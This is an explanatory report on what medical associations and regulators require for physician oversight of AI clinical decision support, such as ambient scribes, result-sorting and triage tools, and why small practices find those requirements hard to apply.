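# Human oversight of clinical AI decision support: what medical bodies require and why small practices struggle to apply it

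## What does it mean for a physician to keep judgement over an AI-assisted decision?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient, such as a likely diagnosis, a risk score or a suggested treatment. Older systems follow fixed rules. For example, an electronic prescribing program warns a doctor who orders two drugs that interact. Newer systems use artificial intelligence (AI) models trained on large collections of text, images or patient records. Practices also use AI for tasks that few people would once have called decision support, such as drafting consultation notes or sorting the day's test results by urgency.

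Medical associations in many countries have adopted much the same rule, that AI may assist but a physician decides. Several prefer the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that the software supports physicians rather than replacing them. The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) has a strict version of the rule, which requires a licensed physician to review AI outputs and keep final authority over them before they affect care.

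A rule that physicians must keep judgement over AI-assisted decisions states a duty but doesn't specify who checks what, when and how, or what record they keep. A hospital can have a committee or an informatics department write those procedures. A small practice, with up to about ten physicians and no informatics, safety or compliance staff, has to work them out between patients.

### Where the tools enter a decision

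Diagnostic support is the AI-assisted decision most people picture. The physician enters symptoms or uploads a photograph of a skin lesion, and the software returns a list of possible diagnoses or a probability. The patient is in the room, so the physician can compare the suggestion with her own impression. But that impression can depend on when the suggestion arrives. The Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), a report prepared for a meeting on the physician's role, notes that these tools now present recommendations earlier in the clinical process, where they influence what information a clinician gathers next. A physician who sees "probable migraine" halfway through taking a history may ask fewer questions about other causes.

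An ambient scribe, which the British National Health Service (NHS) calls ambient voice technology, records the consultation and drafts the clinical note or letter. In pilot projects it cut documentation time by 31 to 47%, according to the Digital Medicine Society. But it also creates the new task of reviewing and correcting the draft, and it can put factual errors into the medical record. These errors matter, even though the tool looks like a secretarial aid, because other clinicians act on the record. If the draft leaves out that a patient has stopped taking a tablet, the colleague who adjusts the dose three months later will assume the patient still takes it, and by then nobody remembers the conversation well enough to correct the mistake.

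Software that sorts incoming laboratory results puts the worrying ones first. It doesn't recommend treatment, but a result near the bottom of the list may wait until the next day. Triage software similarly estimates how urgent a patient's problem is from their description in an online form. In both cases, the output takes effect before any physician has looked at it, and the only way to find a wrongly ranked item is to read those the software ranked low.

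English general practice is about to see much more AI triage. In July 2026, NHS England, which runs the health service there, promoted the rollout by citing a 29% fall in the number of people queuing on the telephone at a pilot practice in Sussex. *Statistics, claims and AI*, an article in the Trust the Evidence newsletter, describes how its writers tried and failed to obtain the internal evaluation behind the figure, and complained successfully to the regulator. The figure came from comparing telephone data from one winter with the next at that single practice, and the comparison did not cover whether the software put the sickest patients first.

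Other tools draft replies to patients' online portal messages for staff to edit and send. Margaret Lozovatsky, a vice president of the American Medical Association (AMA), said in *Ready for health AI?* (Robeznieks, 2025) that physicians often needed longer to edit a draft than to write a reply from scratch, while nurses and medical assistants had taken to the tools. So the person reviewing a draft may well not be a physician.

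Finally, chat-based reference tools answer typed questions in prose. They include medical products and general chatbots such as ChatGPT. A physician might ask about the right dose for a patient with kidney disease or the causes of an odd combination of symptoms. Unless she copies the answer into the patient's record, the record usually will not show that she used the tool, even if the answer determined what she prescribed.

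### Human in the loop, automation bias and override

"Human in the loop" means that a person must review an AI output before it takes effect. The World Medical Association uses the narrower term "physician-in-the-loop", under which a licensed physician must review outputs before they "shape clinical care". Read literally, that wording is hard to reconcile with a triage queue or a ranked list of results, because the ranking itself shapes care.

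According to the Digital Medicine Society, having a person in the loop describes only a position in a workflow, and real supervision depends on whether clinicians have the time, information and authority to question an output. A physician-owner in a small practice usually has the authority, because no employer can overrule her clinical decisions, but time is scarcer. How much information she has depends on the tool. She can check a draft note against her own memory of the visit, but a risk score alone gives her little to check. Checking is harder still when software works in several steps, proposing a diagnosis, then tests, then a plan, because an early mistake can carry through to a plan that seems coherent.

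Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. A physician may follow a wrong suggestion, or fail to look for a problem because the software raised no alarm. Carelessness can cause this, but so can a tool's reliability. When a tool is right 98 times in 100, its users repeatedly find that checking was unnecessary, so they may become less attentive just as the remaining errors become rarer and harder to spot.

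A physician keeps her judgement over an AI-assisted decision if she would have decided differently had the output contained an error that a competent physician could detect, however often she agrees with the software. Overrides, in which a clinician rejects or changes an AI recommendation, are the visible sign of independent judgement, but counting them is a poor way to measure it. A physician who changes nothing in a hundred draft notes may have an excellent AI scribe or may have stopped reading. Overrides can also be mistaken, as when a physician dismisses a correct warning. A signature on the note does not show whether the physician would have noticed an error.

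### Who can say "must"

Documents about AI in medicine are full of the word "must", and its force depends on who wrote it.

Medical associations such as the AMA and the British Medical Association speak for doctors nationally, and the World Medical Association brings these bodies together internationally. An association can set ethical standards for its members and lobby governments, but it cannot take away a doctor's licence. In June 2026, the AMA passed a resolution requiring its own leaders to advocate for laws under which AI tools would work at the direction of the treating physician, according to the news report reposted in Awesome Capital's *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026). The resolution binds only those leaders, so a family doctor in Ohio has no new duty until a legislature or regulator acts.

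Licensing bodies have direct power over individual doctors. The United Kingdom has the General Medical Council, and in the United States each state has a medical board. A doctor who ignores a licensing body's requirement risks an investigation and, at worst, the loss of the right to practise.

The Care Quality Commission, which inspects general practices in England, has published a page on how its inspectors may look at a practice's use of AI. The questions are about the practice as a whole, such as who approved the tool and what happens when something goes wrong.

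A legislature can bind all of these parties and also the companies that sell the software, which the other bodies mostly have no authority over. Courts apply the law and may consult professional guidance when deciding what a reasonable doctor would have done, so an association's advice can indirectly gain some legal weight.

A practice may face several of these bodies at once. The Royal College of General Practitioners' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists well over a dozen British documents, from the General Medical Council, the Care Quality Commission, the Welsh Government, several NHS bodies and others, but notes that no national guidance deals specifically with AI in general practice. The college is the professional body for family doctors, or general practitioners (GPs). Like the associations, it sets standards and campaigns but does not license anyone.

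### How many physicians use AI

The most quoted American figure, 81%, comes from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, presents this as the share of physicians who use AI, but the survey report describes it as "awareness or use". Of the 1,342 physicians who answered the question, 72% had brought at least one AI application into their work, and another 9% were unsure which applications their practice offered. The 2023 survey, which found 38%, had no "unsure" option, so it is fairer to compare 38% with 72%. That increase is slightly less than the doubling in the headline, and the list of applications has also grown since 2023.

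Physicians used AI mostly to handle text. In the same survey, 39% used it to summarise research and standards of care, 28% to document visits, charts or billing codes, 19% to draft replies to patients and 17% to help with diagnosis. More recent figures for primary care suggest heavier use close to the clinical decision. In a West Health-Gallup survey of 1,007 American clinicians, 78% of primary care doctors used AI to look up medications, 53% to review test results or imaging and 45% to record and transcribe appointments (Thompson, 2026, *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*). Only one in five of the clinicians had any formal training in AI.

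These numbers describe small practices only loosely. The median respondent to the AMA survey worked in a practice of 26 physicians, and 11% worked alone. Robeznieks reports that in an earlier wave of the survey, 64% of physicians in private practice used AI, compared with 72% of employed physicians. The gap is modest, but private physicians do their own research and contracting, while an employer usually selects the product and negotiates the contract. Even one private group of 30 physicians and 60 nurse practitioners, several times the size of a small practice, found the record systems with the most built-in AI too expensive.

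For the United Kingdom, the main source is *How are GPs using AI?*, which the health think tank Nuffield Trust wrote with the Royal College of General Practitioners and published in December 2025. Of the 2,108 practising GPs who responded, 28% used AI tools in their work. Of all respondents, 13% used tools that their practice provided, 11% used tools they had obtained themselves, and 4% used both. About half of the AI users had therefore obtained at least one tool themselves. The Royal College of General Practitioners' *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* (2025) gives ChatGPT as an example of such a tool.

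In the Royal College of General Practitioners' *GP Voice Survey* (2025), 37% of GPs who used AI took notes with a tool from their practice and 20% with one of their own. For clinical decision support, the task closest to diagnosis and treatment, 9% used a practice tool and 19% used their own. A practice cannot write a procedure for checking any of these personal tools that it doesn't know about.

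The college's figure may be out of date and unrepresentative, because it collected the answers in July and August 2025 and fewer than 5% of the members it contacted replied. Use has probably risen since. Baker, in *Your GP is probably using ChatGPT. The NHS needs to clamp down*, cites a survey in which 99% of GPs had at least once used a general chatbot to help diagnose a patient. That is weak evidence of a rise at most, because Baker is a director of a company that sells a competing medical product, the article does not give the sample size, and "at least once" includes GPs who do not currently use a chatbot. The gap between 28% and 72% also does not prove that American doctors are so far ahead, because the AMA surveyed all specialties, half a year later, and its list of 17 applications included translation and billing.

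### Six questions for reading guidance

Whether a document contains a procedure or only a principle becomes clear from a few practical questions.

1. Who must review the output? The answer may be a licensed physician, any clinician or simply "a human". If only a physician will do, a nurse cannot release a drafted message alone.
2. Which outputs need review? A rule for "diagnosis and treatment" may leave out the scribe's note and the order of the results list, although both affect later decisions.
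3. When does the review take place? Checking every output before it takes effect is a different job from checking a sample at the end of the month.
4. What does the practice record? It might keep only the signed note, or an audit trail: a time-stamped record of what the AI produced, what the clinician did with it and what was finally decided.
5. Who supplies the time or the money? The Royal College of General Practitioners, for example, wants the bodies that commission care to offer practices clinical safety experts and central purchasing. Where a document names nobody, the cost falls on the practice.
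6. What provision is there for small practices? A duty to convene a governance committee means little where the whole staff could share one table.

### An example practice

The calculations here use an invented practice with a nurse, a manager and two physicians, who own it. Each physician sees 20 patients a day. The practice uses an ambient scribe, a program that sorts test results and a chat-based reference tool. The scribe drafts one note per visit, which makes 40 notes a day, or 200 in a five-day week, not counting the output of the other two tools.

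Suppose a patient takes an ACE inhibitor, a common blood pressure drug that can raise potassium. She tells Dr A that she has switched to a potassium-based salt substitute, which can raise it further. The scribe's draft note omits this, and Dr A, running late, signs it. Two days later, a blood test shows slightly raised potassium. The sorting program places the result among the mild abnormalities, and Dr B, who is covering that day, reaches it in the evening. Dr B finds no explanation in the note beyond the drug and asks the reference tool what to do about a small rise in a patient on an ACE inhibitor. The tool suggests repeating the test in two weeks, which is reasonable given what Dr B typed in. Dr B agrees, and the patient keeps using the salt substitute. A licensed physician reviewed the note, the result and the answer, and was free to override each of them. Dr A had the best chance of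 catching the omission when signing the note, because the conversation was still fresh.

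## What do the World Medical Association and the American Medical Association ask for?

The World Medical Association (WMA) adopted its current statement on AI in Porto in October 2025, replacing one from 2019. In the earlier statement, the WMA urged national medical associations to campaign for physician involvement in developing AI and for "appropriate government and professional oversight", but set no rule about who should check an AI output (WMA, 2019). The 2025 statement adds a physician-in-the-loop rule and also covers consent, data protection, training and monitoring.

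The AMA has three main policies on clinical AI. Its House of Delegates, the assembly of physicians and medical students that sets the association's policy, adopted them in 2018, 2019 and 2024. *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence* (Gold, 2026) reprints their text as of April 2026. H-480.940, the oldest, commits the association to promoting well-designed AI and educating physicians about it. H-480.939 mostly concerns payment and liability. H-480.931 contains the rules for using AI on patients. Delegates could not agree on the trustees' report behind it in June 2024, so they postponed the decision until November, as The Hospitalist reported.

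### Who must review

Both bodies want a licensed physician to oversee clinical AI decision support. The World Medical Association specifies a physician "rather than any user". When several professions share a patient's care, the physician should consult the others but keeps ultimate clinical responsibility.

In H-480.931, the AMA defines a "qualified human" as a licensed physician with the qualifications and training to provide the same service without AI. The term is therefore narrower than "physician". Suppose a family doctor uses software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye damage. If she never learned to grade such photographs herself, she satisfies the WMA's rule because she has a licence, but she does not meet the AMA's definition.

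This makes sense as a safeguard, since someone who cannot do a task is poorly equipped to notice when software does it wrong. But it discourages one of the uses that most appeals to practices without a specialist on site, because a doctor who relies on AI for a skill she lacks is not qualified to oversee it. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a proposal to the AMA's section for private practice physicians, lists as one of AI's benefits that rural primary care doctors could offer care similar to that in cities.

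The AMA has not used the term consistently. Its press release for the explainable AI policy it adopted in June 2025 described explanations that "physicians, and other qualified humans" could interpret and act on. That wording seems to include nurses and pharmacists, whom the 2024 definition excludes. For the example practice, the safe assumption is that the nurse can help with the checking but cannot be the person whose check counts.

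### Which outputs, and when

The World Medical Association (WMA) requires "all AI outputs" to be reviewed before use. But in the preamble to the same statement, it accepts that "in specific, well-defined tasks AI may perform independently", provided a human remains accountable. The WMA does not list these tasks or say who should define them.

There are at least two ways to reconcile these passages. "Independently" may mean that the software does the work unaided, as an AI scribe does when it drafts a note, and that a physician still reviews the result before anyone relies on it. Alternatively, the well-defined tasks may be exceptions, where a physician is responsible for the results without reviewing each one.

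The choice matters a good deal for the program that sorts test results in the example practice. If the physicians must check the ranking before anyone works from it, they have to read all the results first, and the program saves them no time. If the ranking is an exception, they can use it without checking it first and supervise it some other way, perhaps by reading a sample of the results it placed last. That is more workable, but it means reading "all" as "most" and leaving each practice to decide what counts as an exception.

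In its paragraph on scope, the WMA asks only for "appropriate human oversight" of administrative systems and does not mention a physician, so a practice might also get around the rule by calling its sorting program administrative. Calling the scribe administrative would be harder, because the statement's appendix gives "documentation drafts" as an example of clinical content.

AMA policy H-480.931 is looser. Under it, oversight should be proportionate to the harm a tool could do, and "with few exceptions, there generally should be" a qualified human in the loop who can intervene or override. The words "with few exceptions" and "generally" leave room for tools that act alone, though the AMA does not name the exceptions.

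The same policy comes closest to describing a procedure when it calls for "specified" points at which the qualified human intervenes. To follow this literally, a practice would have to write down when a physician reviews each tool's output. For the sorting program, the rule might be that a physician reads the whole list by the end of the day. The AMA does not say who specifies these points or how many each tool needs.

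The AMA does add that the greater the potential harm, the earlier in the care plan the physician should apply her judgement. If a program rewrites an exercise leaflet in simpler words, she can check the result just before the patient gets it. If a program advises whether someone with chest pain needs an ambulance, she has to check the advice before the patient acts on it. This makes sense, because a mistake that is caught late may already have led to other tests and treatments. But the AMA gives no scale of harm, and risk is not always visible in advance. The raised potassium in the example looked minor only because the note lacked a fact. A practice that checked items in order of apparent risk would have left it until late, as Dr B did.

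The AMA's rule for generated text is simpler and stricter. Software may not create records, messages or other content on a physician's behalf without that physician's consent and final review. This covers all 40 of the scribe's daily notes. It also seems to cover a portal reply that a nurse edits and sends in the doctor's name, but may not cover one sent in the nurse's own name. The policy does not define what counts as a review, so Dr A, who opened and signed the draft but missed the salt substitute, arguably complied.

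### Records, skills and paperwork

The World Medical Association's statement calls for "mechanisms" for tracking AI recommendations and their relationship to final clinical decisions. Such a record could show whether a physician ever departs from the software's recommendations, and in what kinds of cases. The statement does not specify who should keep the record, what it should contain, or how long to retain it.

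A log of this kind is also data about clinicians, and the WMA sets conditions for such data. Physicians must agree to its purpose, nobody may use it to penalise them, and the practice should make it anonymous where feasible. Anonymity is not feasible in a practice with two physicians, because each can recognise her own decisions and infer that the rest are her partner's.

H-480.931 is more definite. When AI directly affects patient care, access to care, medical decision making or the medical record, the record should show that AI was involved. An AI scribe writes part of the record, so the rule applies to every note it drafts. The rule does not require documenting what the physician changed or why, which the WMA's tracking would capture.

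The AMA asks for documentation "without increasing administrative burden", and the WMA wants disclosures that add no paperwork or administrative tasks. A practice can meet both demands only if the software marks its own output, so compliance depends largely on what the vendor has built.

The WMA also tells healthcare organisations to establish independent oversight of how they safeguard patient and clinician data, for example through data protection officers, ethics committees and periodic external audits. This provision does not cover the supervision of clinical decisions. Two physicians who own their practice could hardly provide independent oversight themselves, so they would have to pay someone from outside.

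The WMA is concerned that physicians who delegate a task to software may lose the ability to do it. It says organisations should therefore provide continuing education, simulation exercises, periodic practice of the skills, and documented failover procedures, which are instructions for working when the system is down. A two-doctor practice could write these instructions in an afternoon, but it would have to buy or borrow simulation exercises, which a teaching hospital already has.

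Under the AMA's definition, a qualified human must be able to provide the service without AI. A physician who has let software read every electrocardiogram for five years may therefore have lost the skill she needs to qualify as an overseer, even though her licence is unchanged. The AMA does not suggest how to check whether a physician still has that skill.

### Risks a practice cannot mitigate

Under H-480.931, practices and institutions should also not use AI that introduces "overall or disparate risk that is beyond their capabilities to mitigate". Disparate risk falls more heavily on some groups of patients, for example because the training data included few people like them.

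A strict reading of this rule would exclude nearly every tool for a solo doctor. She cannot test a model before buying it, and she sees too few cases to notice when its performance slips. Suppose she signs 100 scribe notes a week and one note in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, so that she meets one about every ten weeks. If an update doubled the rate, she would find about ten errors in a year instead of five, assuming she caught every one, and she could learn very little from a shorter period. She has even less chance of noticing that the tool performs worse for a group that makes up a twentieth of her patients.

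But a doctor can sometimes mitigate a risk without measuring it. If she reads each draft note on the day of the visit, she removes much of the scribe's risk without knowing its error rate, because she can remember what the patient told her. She can do less about the sorting program, because its mistakes are among results she has no reason to open early, and almost nothing about retinal software if she cannot read the photographs. This reading of the rule seems fairer, and it makes the rule depend more on the tool than on the size of the practice. A solo doctor has to consider whether she would notice a tool's mistakes during her ordinary work, and decline the tool or arrange an extra check if she would not.

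Physicians need information from vendors to evaluate a tool, and AMA policy H-480.931 lists what developers should disclose before a sale, including the patients and practice settings they designed the tool for, its known limitations, and its performance in similar settings. If a developer withholds this information, the AMA advises physicians to consider carefully whether to use the product. A hospital system can make disclosure a condition of a large contract, but a solo doctor usually has to accept the standard terms or go without the tool.

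The rule is also one-sided because it counts the risk that a tool introduces but not the risk of working without it. A tired doctor typing notes in the evening leaves things out too. Elsewhere in the same policy, the AMA wants risk management to maximize AI's benefits as well as limit its harms, which suggests that it did not intend doctors to ignore the risk of working without AI.

AMA policy H-480.931 adds that a practice should use generative AI, such as scribes and chatbots, only where it has appropriate policies in place. These should deal with false or unverifiable answers, out-of-date training data, bias, privacy, cybersecurity, liability and the lack of outside checks on the tool's performance. The AMA publishes a separate governance toolkit to help practices write such policies. Taken literally, this condition means a solo doctor must write a policy for herself before she types a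 clinical question into a chatbot. A written policy makes more sense if she has a nurse or a receptionist who might use the same chatbot, but H-480.931 applies the same condition to solo practices and large health systems.

In H-480.939, the AMA commits to arguing that payment and coverage policies must make AI designed for small practices affordable and available, and must not favour large institutions. It opposes making physicians bear the cost of acquiring, implementing and maintaining AI without sufficient payment, and penalising those who do not use AI while standards are unsettled. The WMA mentions low-resource settings but not small practices.

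This is a position on who should pay, directed at insurers and governments. It has been AMA policy since 2019, but cost was still an obstacle for the private group mentioned earlier. The policy covers the price of the software but does not specifically include payment for the hours physicians spend checking its output.

### What the AMA decided in June 2026

Delegates brought three proposals about AI that acts without a physician to the AMA's annual meeting in Chicago. The Texas delegation wanted the association to campaign for a ban on AI as an independent diagnostic or prescribing tool, a position the Texas Medical Association had already taken, according to Pierce in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. Tyroch proposed model legislation with a similar aim and cited a Utah pilot project that lets software from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions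 independently. The third proposal would have allowed such software if an appropriate body licensed it and physicians supervised it directly.

AMA's *Organized Medical Staff Section Report A Consent Calendar* (2026) records that the first official advice was to refer the Texas and Tyroch proposals for study. The reference committee, a panel that hears testimony and recommends wording to the House, then supported the ban. According to the preliminary record in AMA's *Final Report of Reference Committee B* (2026), the House adopted a text that contains no prohibition but kept the title "Prohibiting the Independent Practice of Medicine by Artificial Intelligence".

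Under that text, the AMA will campaign for laws requiring autonomous and semi-autonomous tools to work within a physician-led team and at the direction of the treating physician. The tools would also have to respect continuity of care, have auditable data on safety and efficacy, be subject to the relevant regulations and conform to existing AMA policy. The association will also study how governments might license such systems.

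The AMA's phrase "at the direction of" is weaker than the WMA's "review". A physician could direct a program to renew blood pressure prescriptions for patients whose readings are stable, and then never see the individual renewals. Read strictly, the WMA's rule would require her to review each one before it reached the pharmacy. The last condition makes the AMA's text somewhat stricter, because existing policy includes H-480.931 and its points of intervention, but that policy also allows exceptions it does not specify. The adopted wording is more permissive than the AMA's statement to the press that its new policies treat AI as an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker.

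*With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) describes the AMA's other decisions. The AMA will work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for how decision support tools cite and grade medical evidence. It will also support best practices for using AI in physician-led teams. And it "highly recommended" training, on both benefits and potential harms, before anyone uses AI in the medical record. The training is the only item a small practice could act on right away, but the recommendation doesn't include a syllabus or number of hours.

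The AMA's policy on insurers is more specific than anything it has written for physicians' own use of AI. When a health plan uses AI to review claims, the AMA wants an audit at least once a year, and another whenever the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines change materially. Under H-480.931, if software recommends denying care, the case must go automatically to a physician in the specialty that usually treats the condition, who must hold an unrestricted licence in the state where the patient would receive the care. The treating physician must have a chance to discuss the case before the denial.

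### The proposal for regular review meetings

One AMA member, Gold, did propose a specific process for physicians. Resolution 5, which Gold submitted in April 2026 to the Organized Medical Staff Section, the part of the AMA for physicians on the medical staffs of hospitals and similar institutions, recommended that hospitals "and other medical treatment establishments" hold regular physician-led meetings, for example weekly or monthly. At each meeting, the physicians would review the outcomes of every patient whose care had involved AI recommendations since the last one, review proposed treatments, and look for delayed consequences of earlier care.

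AMA's *Preliminary Report of the Organized Medical Staff Section Reference Committee* (2026) replaces the proposed meetings with a call for medical staffs to include "physician reviews of all augmented intelligence recommendations that impact patient care". The committee heard what it called universally strong support, but it did not want to prescribe a method or a frequency. It worried about adding another meeting when many facilities already had AI committees that were "presumably" starting to do this work, and it thought each facility should decide the logistics.

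The proposal went to the full House as Resolution 248, and the reference committee recommended adopting it with amendments. The committee's recommendation does not decide the House's vote, as the fate of the ban on autonomous AI shows. Henry does not list the resolution among the meeting's decisions, so it is best treated as a proposal.

A small practice would have struggled with the original version. If AI advice played a part in a quarter of the example practice's 200 weekly visits, a weekly meeting would have to cover 50 patients. At two minutes each, the meeting would take both physicians an hour and 40 minutes.

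The committee's substitute does not reduce that work, though. It still calls for a review of every recommendation, and drops only the instruction about when and how to do it. It also loses the most useful part of Gold's idea, looking at how patients fared afterwards. A physician who checks a recommendation when it appears can judge only whether it seems reasonable, and Dr B's advice from the reference tool did seem reasonable. At a meeting a few days later, both physicians would have seen the potassium result, including Dr A, who had heard about the salt substitute. She might have forgotten about it by then, but nothing else in the practice's routine gave her the chance to remember.

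### The case for leaving the procedure open

A single procedure would have to fit very different settings, because the World Medical Association writes for national associations whose members work under different laws and in places ranging from university hospitals to village clinics. A rule that a physician must countersign within 24 hours might suit a group practice in Chicago but be impossible for a doctor who visits a remote clinic once a week.

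Detailed rules can also harm the smallest organisations most. When the AMA committee that removed the review meetings considered a separate resolution on hospital bylaws, it heard that new mandates could have unforeseen consequences for smaller facilities with fewer resources. A physician in a two-doctor practice may well prefer a vague duty to a precise one designed for a hospital.

A detailed checking procedure could also have become outdated quickly. If WMA delegates had written one in 2019, they would probably have designed it for image analysis and risk prediction, because that year's statement named diagnostic imaging and predictive analytics among the most promising uses. The statement did not mention software that drafts a note from a conversation, which is now one of the most common uses of AI in medicine. By contrast, AMA delegates reaffirmed the association's general 2018 principles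 in 2025, although a sceptic would say the principles lasted because they rule out so little.

These are good reasons not to fix the details of each check, such as how many of a program's results to sample. They are weaker reasons for leaving out who reviews, what counts as a review and what the practice writes down, because these change little from one product to the next. The AMA's rules for insurers show that it can write instructions that still apply when the software is updated. An insurer has compliance staff and can carry out an annual audit, which a small practice cannot. But checking again after a material change would take a practice little work, provided the vendor tells it about the change.

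Leaving the details to others also works only if someone supplies them. In H-480.931, the AMA assigns the setting of standards for each field to specialty societies, clinical experts and informaticists, and H-480.939 has called for practice guidelines since 2019. Within a hospital, the organised medical staff can fill the gap. HealthExec's *Medical staff must have a say in what AI is adopted* describes the 2024 AMA policy that gave medical staff a part in choosing and implementing AI. State associations are closer to small practices, but they do not necessarily add detail. The Washington State Medical Association's policy *Ensuring Physician Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for "meaningful and accountable physician oversight" in three short paragraphs, but does not define "meaningful" or "accountable".

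A middle course would be a default procedure that practices may depart from if they record why. For example, the default might require the physician who saw the patient to check every AI-drafted note the same day against her own memory of the visit. A remote clinic could adapt this procedure and a hospital could improve on it, while a practice without time to design its own would still have one to follow. Neither the WMA nor the AMA has offered such a default in its policies.

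## What do medical associations in other countries specify?

The WMA and AMA policies lack a default checking procedure. National associations and colleges are more likely to provide one because they are closer to everyday practice than the WMA, and some write only for family doctors. Australian guidance comes closest, but it covers only AI scribes. Much of the guidance from other countries concerns the responsibilities of governments, health services and software companies to doctors.

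### Britain

The British Medical Association's *Principles for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and its application in healthcare*, published in October 2024, includes two requirements about doctors. They "must have the ability to challenge decisions made by AI" and "must continue to be trained in skills that AI might replace". Neither requirement specifies an action for doctors to take. Their ability to challenge an output depends on the supplier's design and their employer's attitude, and keeping their skills depends partly on who pays for the training. None of the principles requires doctors to review an output before acting on it or specifies what they should record afterwards.

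The BMA asks more of the NHS, saying that health services "must fund" both the development of AI and the changes it requires, so that staff have the training, time and infrastructure to oversee it safely. Like the Digital Medicine Society, it thinks oversight suffers when staff have no time to question outputs. No other association in this comparison says who should pay for oversight time. But many British general practices are owned by doctors who work in them, so these partners are also the employer. Unless the NHS pays for the extra time, the practice has to pay for it from its own income.

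The BMA also wants evidence from real-world settings before health services adopt a tool widely. It gives the example of a Google system for detecting retinal disease. The system matched specialists during development, but in Thai hospitals it rejected more than a fifth of the images because staff were photographing dozens of patients quickly in poor light. A family doctor who photographs retinas between appointments probably works in conditions closer to those in the Thai hospitals than to those in development.

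These principles may not be the BMA's latest policy. *Highlights from ARM 2026* (2026) lists AI on the agenda of the association's annual representative meeting on 23 June 2026.

*Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, issued in spring 2025 by GPCE, the BMA's committee for GPs in England, gives more detail on scribes. It opens with the committee officers' comment on regulation, data protection and indemnity. The rules on checking are in the next part, which summarises guidance that NHS England had just published. GPs "must validate, correct, and sign off on all content", and clinical staff must correct errors before a note enters the record. The practice keeps a hazard log, a list of ways the tool could harm patients, and audits its notes. A practice without the skills to do the safety paperwork should ask its integrated care board, the regional NHS body that plans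 and pays for care.

That covers most of the six questions, but the "must" is a requirement from NHS England that the BMA's officers only pass on. The summary also omits how a GP should validate a note, for example whether to check it against her memory or a transcript. NHS England has since revised its guidance, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) lists a version dated September 2026.

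The officers' comment came ahead of "more substantial guidance", according to Pulse, a magazine for GPs. Digital Health's *BMA warns GPs on the ‘substantial’ risks of AI scribing tools* (2025) reports that the BMA published advice in June 2025 warning practices against using scribes without data protection and safety checks. By October, Essex LMC, a local committee representing GPs, was describing the BMA's position as a pause "until we know more about the risks" in *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing Products* (2025). The June advice allows a practice to use a scribe once it has done the checks, whereas a pause requires it to wait, and nobody has said for how long. The college's 2025 survey had already shown that many GPs were not waiting.

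In its own position, published in January 2026, the RCGP mainly asks others to act. It wants commissioners to provide safety experts and central purchasing, and it wants national guidance to settle questions such as liability. It says suppliers "must provide adequate onboarding and support". It also says clinicians "must be given sufficient time and space" to evaluate and adopt AI tools, but doesn't specify who must provide this.

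The RCGP gave more specific evidence that month to a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare, separating the duties of clinicians, manufacturers and regulators (RCGP, 2026). Clinicians "should remain responsible" for using a tool within its intended scope, applying professional judgement, and acting when an output looks unsafe or misleading. Manufacturers should monitor how their tools perform in use and design them to counter automation bias, for instance with prompts to check the output. Regulators should define which software updates trigger a new review. The college also suggests standard safety training for users, refreshed every year at least while the tools are new, and does not accept a vendor's demonstration as a substitute.

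It calls for software that labels AI-generated recommendations, keeps an audit trail showing that a clinician reviewed them, and leaves the clinician free to reject them. This would suit a small practice, because the program would do the record-keeping. But an audit trail, like a signature, may show only that a review took place.

The college also argues that clinicians should not automatically be liable for overriding a tool if they used reasonable judgement and "can justify why". This position does not require clinicians to record overrides, but it gives them some incentive to, because they may not remember their reasons months later.

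The RCGP objects to making every practice repeat much the same risk assessment under safety standards designed for hospitals. SSLMCs, a local body, calls it unrealistic for every practice to appoint its own clinical safety officer. Practices with the same AI scribe face many of the same errors, and a regional team would see more of them than any one practice could. But the team would not know how each practice works, such as whether a doctor signs her notes between patients or leaves them until Friday. Each practice has to do that part of the assessment itself, though it is small enough for a practice manager to do.

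### Australia

The Australian Medical Association's *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2023) states that regulation "must ensure" that clinical decisions have "specified human intervention points" and that the final decision is "not merely a tick-box exercise". It cites the Canadian government's directive on automated decision making as a model. The American Medical Association called for specified points of intervention a year later, but neither association has said where those points should be.

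The 2023 statement is also inconsistent about who makes the final decision. Different paragraphs assign it to "a human", to a human who is "usually a medical practitioner", to "the medical practitioner", and to the patient and the medical professional together. If software drafts advice to a patient about a minor side effect, a practice nurse could approve it under the first wording but not the third. The Australian Medical Association's press release *AMA calls for expert clinical oversight of the use of AI* (August 2025) keeps the broadest wording. The final decision "should always be made by a human", and accountability "must remain with the clinician or clinical team". This is looser than the WMA's physician-in-the-loop rule. The association also asks the government for a dedicated group of health experts to guide regulation, but gives doctors no new instructions.

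Unlike most of the associations, the Australian Medical Association explicitly includes doctors who work alone. It says healthcare organisations "from hospitals to individual private practitioners" must set up "robust and effective frameworks" for managing risk before they change their work to use AI. In the same statement, it says regulation "must not impose additional burdens of compliance on the medical profession". These demands don't contradict each other, because the first applies to practices and the second to regulators, but a solo doctor who writes a risk framework does the compliance work even if no regulator asked for it. The association describes its statement as "not guidance on how and where to apply AI", so she would have to look elsewhere for help writing the framework.

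Advice from the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners (RACGP) has become much more concrete since 2024. In April of that year, its *Artificial intelligence in primary care* asked whether a GP should have the right to override a machine's diagnosis, and whether a machine should ever override a GP, but left both questions open. It also warned that reviewing and editing an AI scribe's notes could become low-value work that replaced typing.

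By October 2025, the RACGP had a fact sheet, *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes*, that tells GPs to do that reviewing. The college says the output "must be carefully checked by the GP using the technology". The GP should do this as soon as possible after the consultation, look for both false statements and omissions, correct the text, and add her own observations before signing. The instruction to look for omissions is particularly useful because she can find them only by recalling what the patient said, whereas a false statement is visible on the page. If Dr A had asked herself what the patient had told her that was not in the draft, she would have been more likely to remember the salt substitute.

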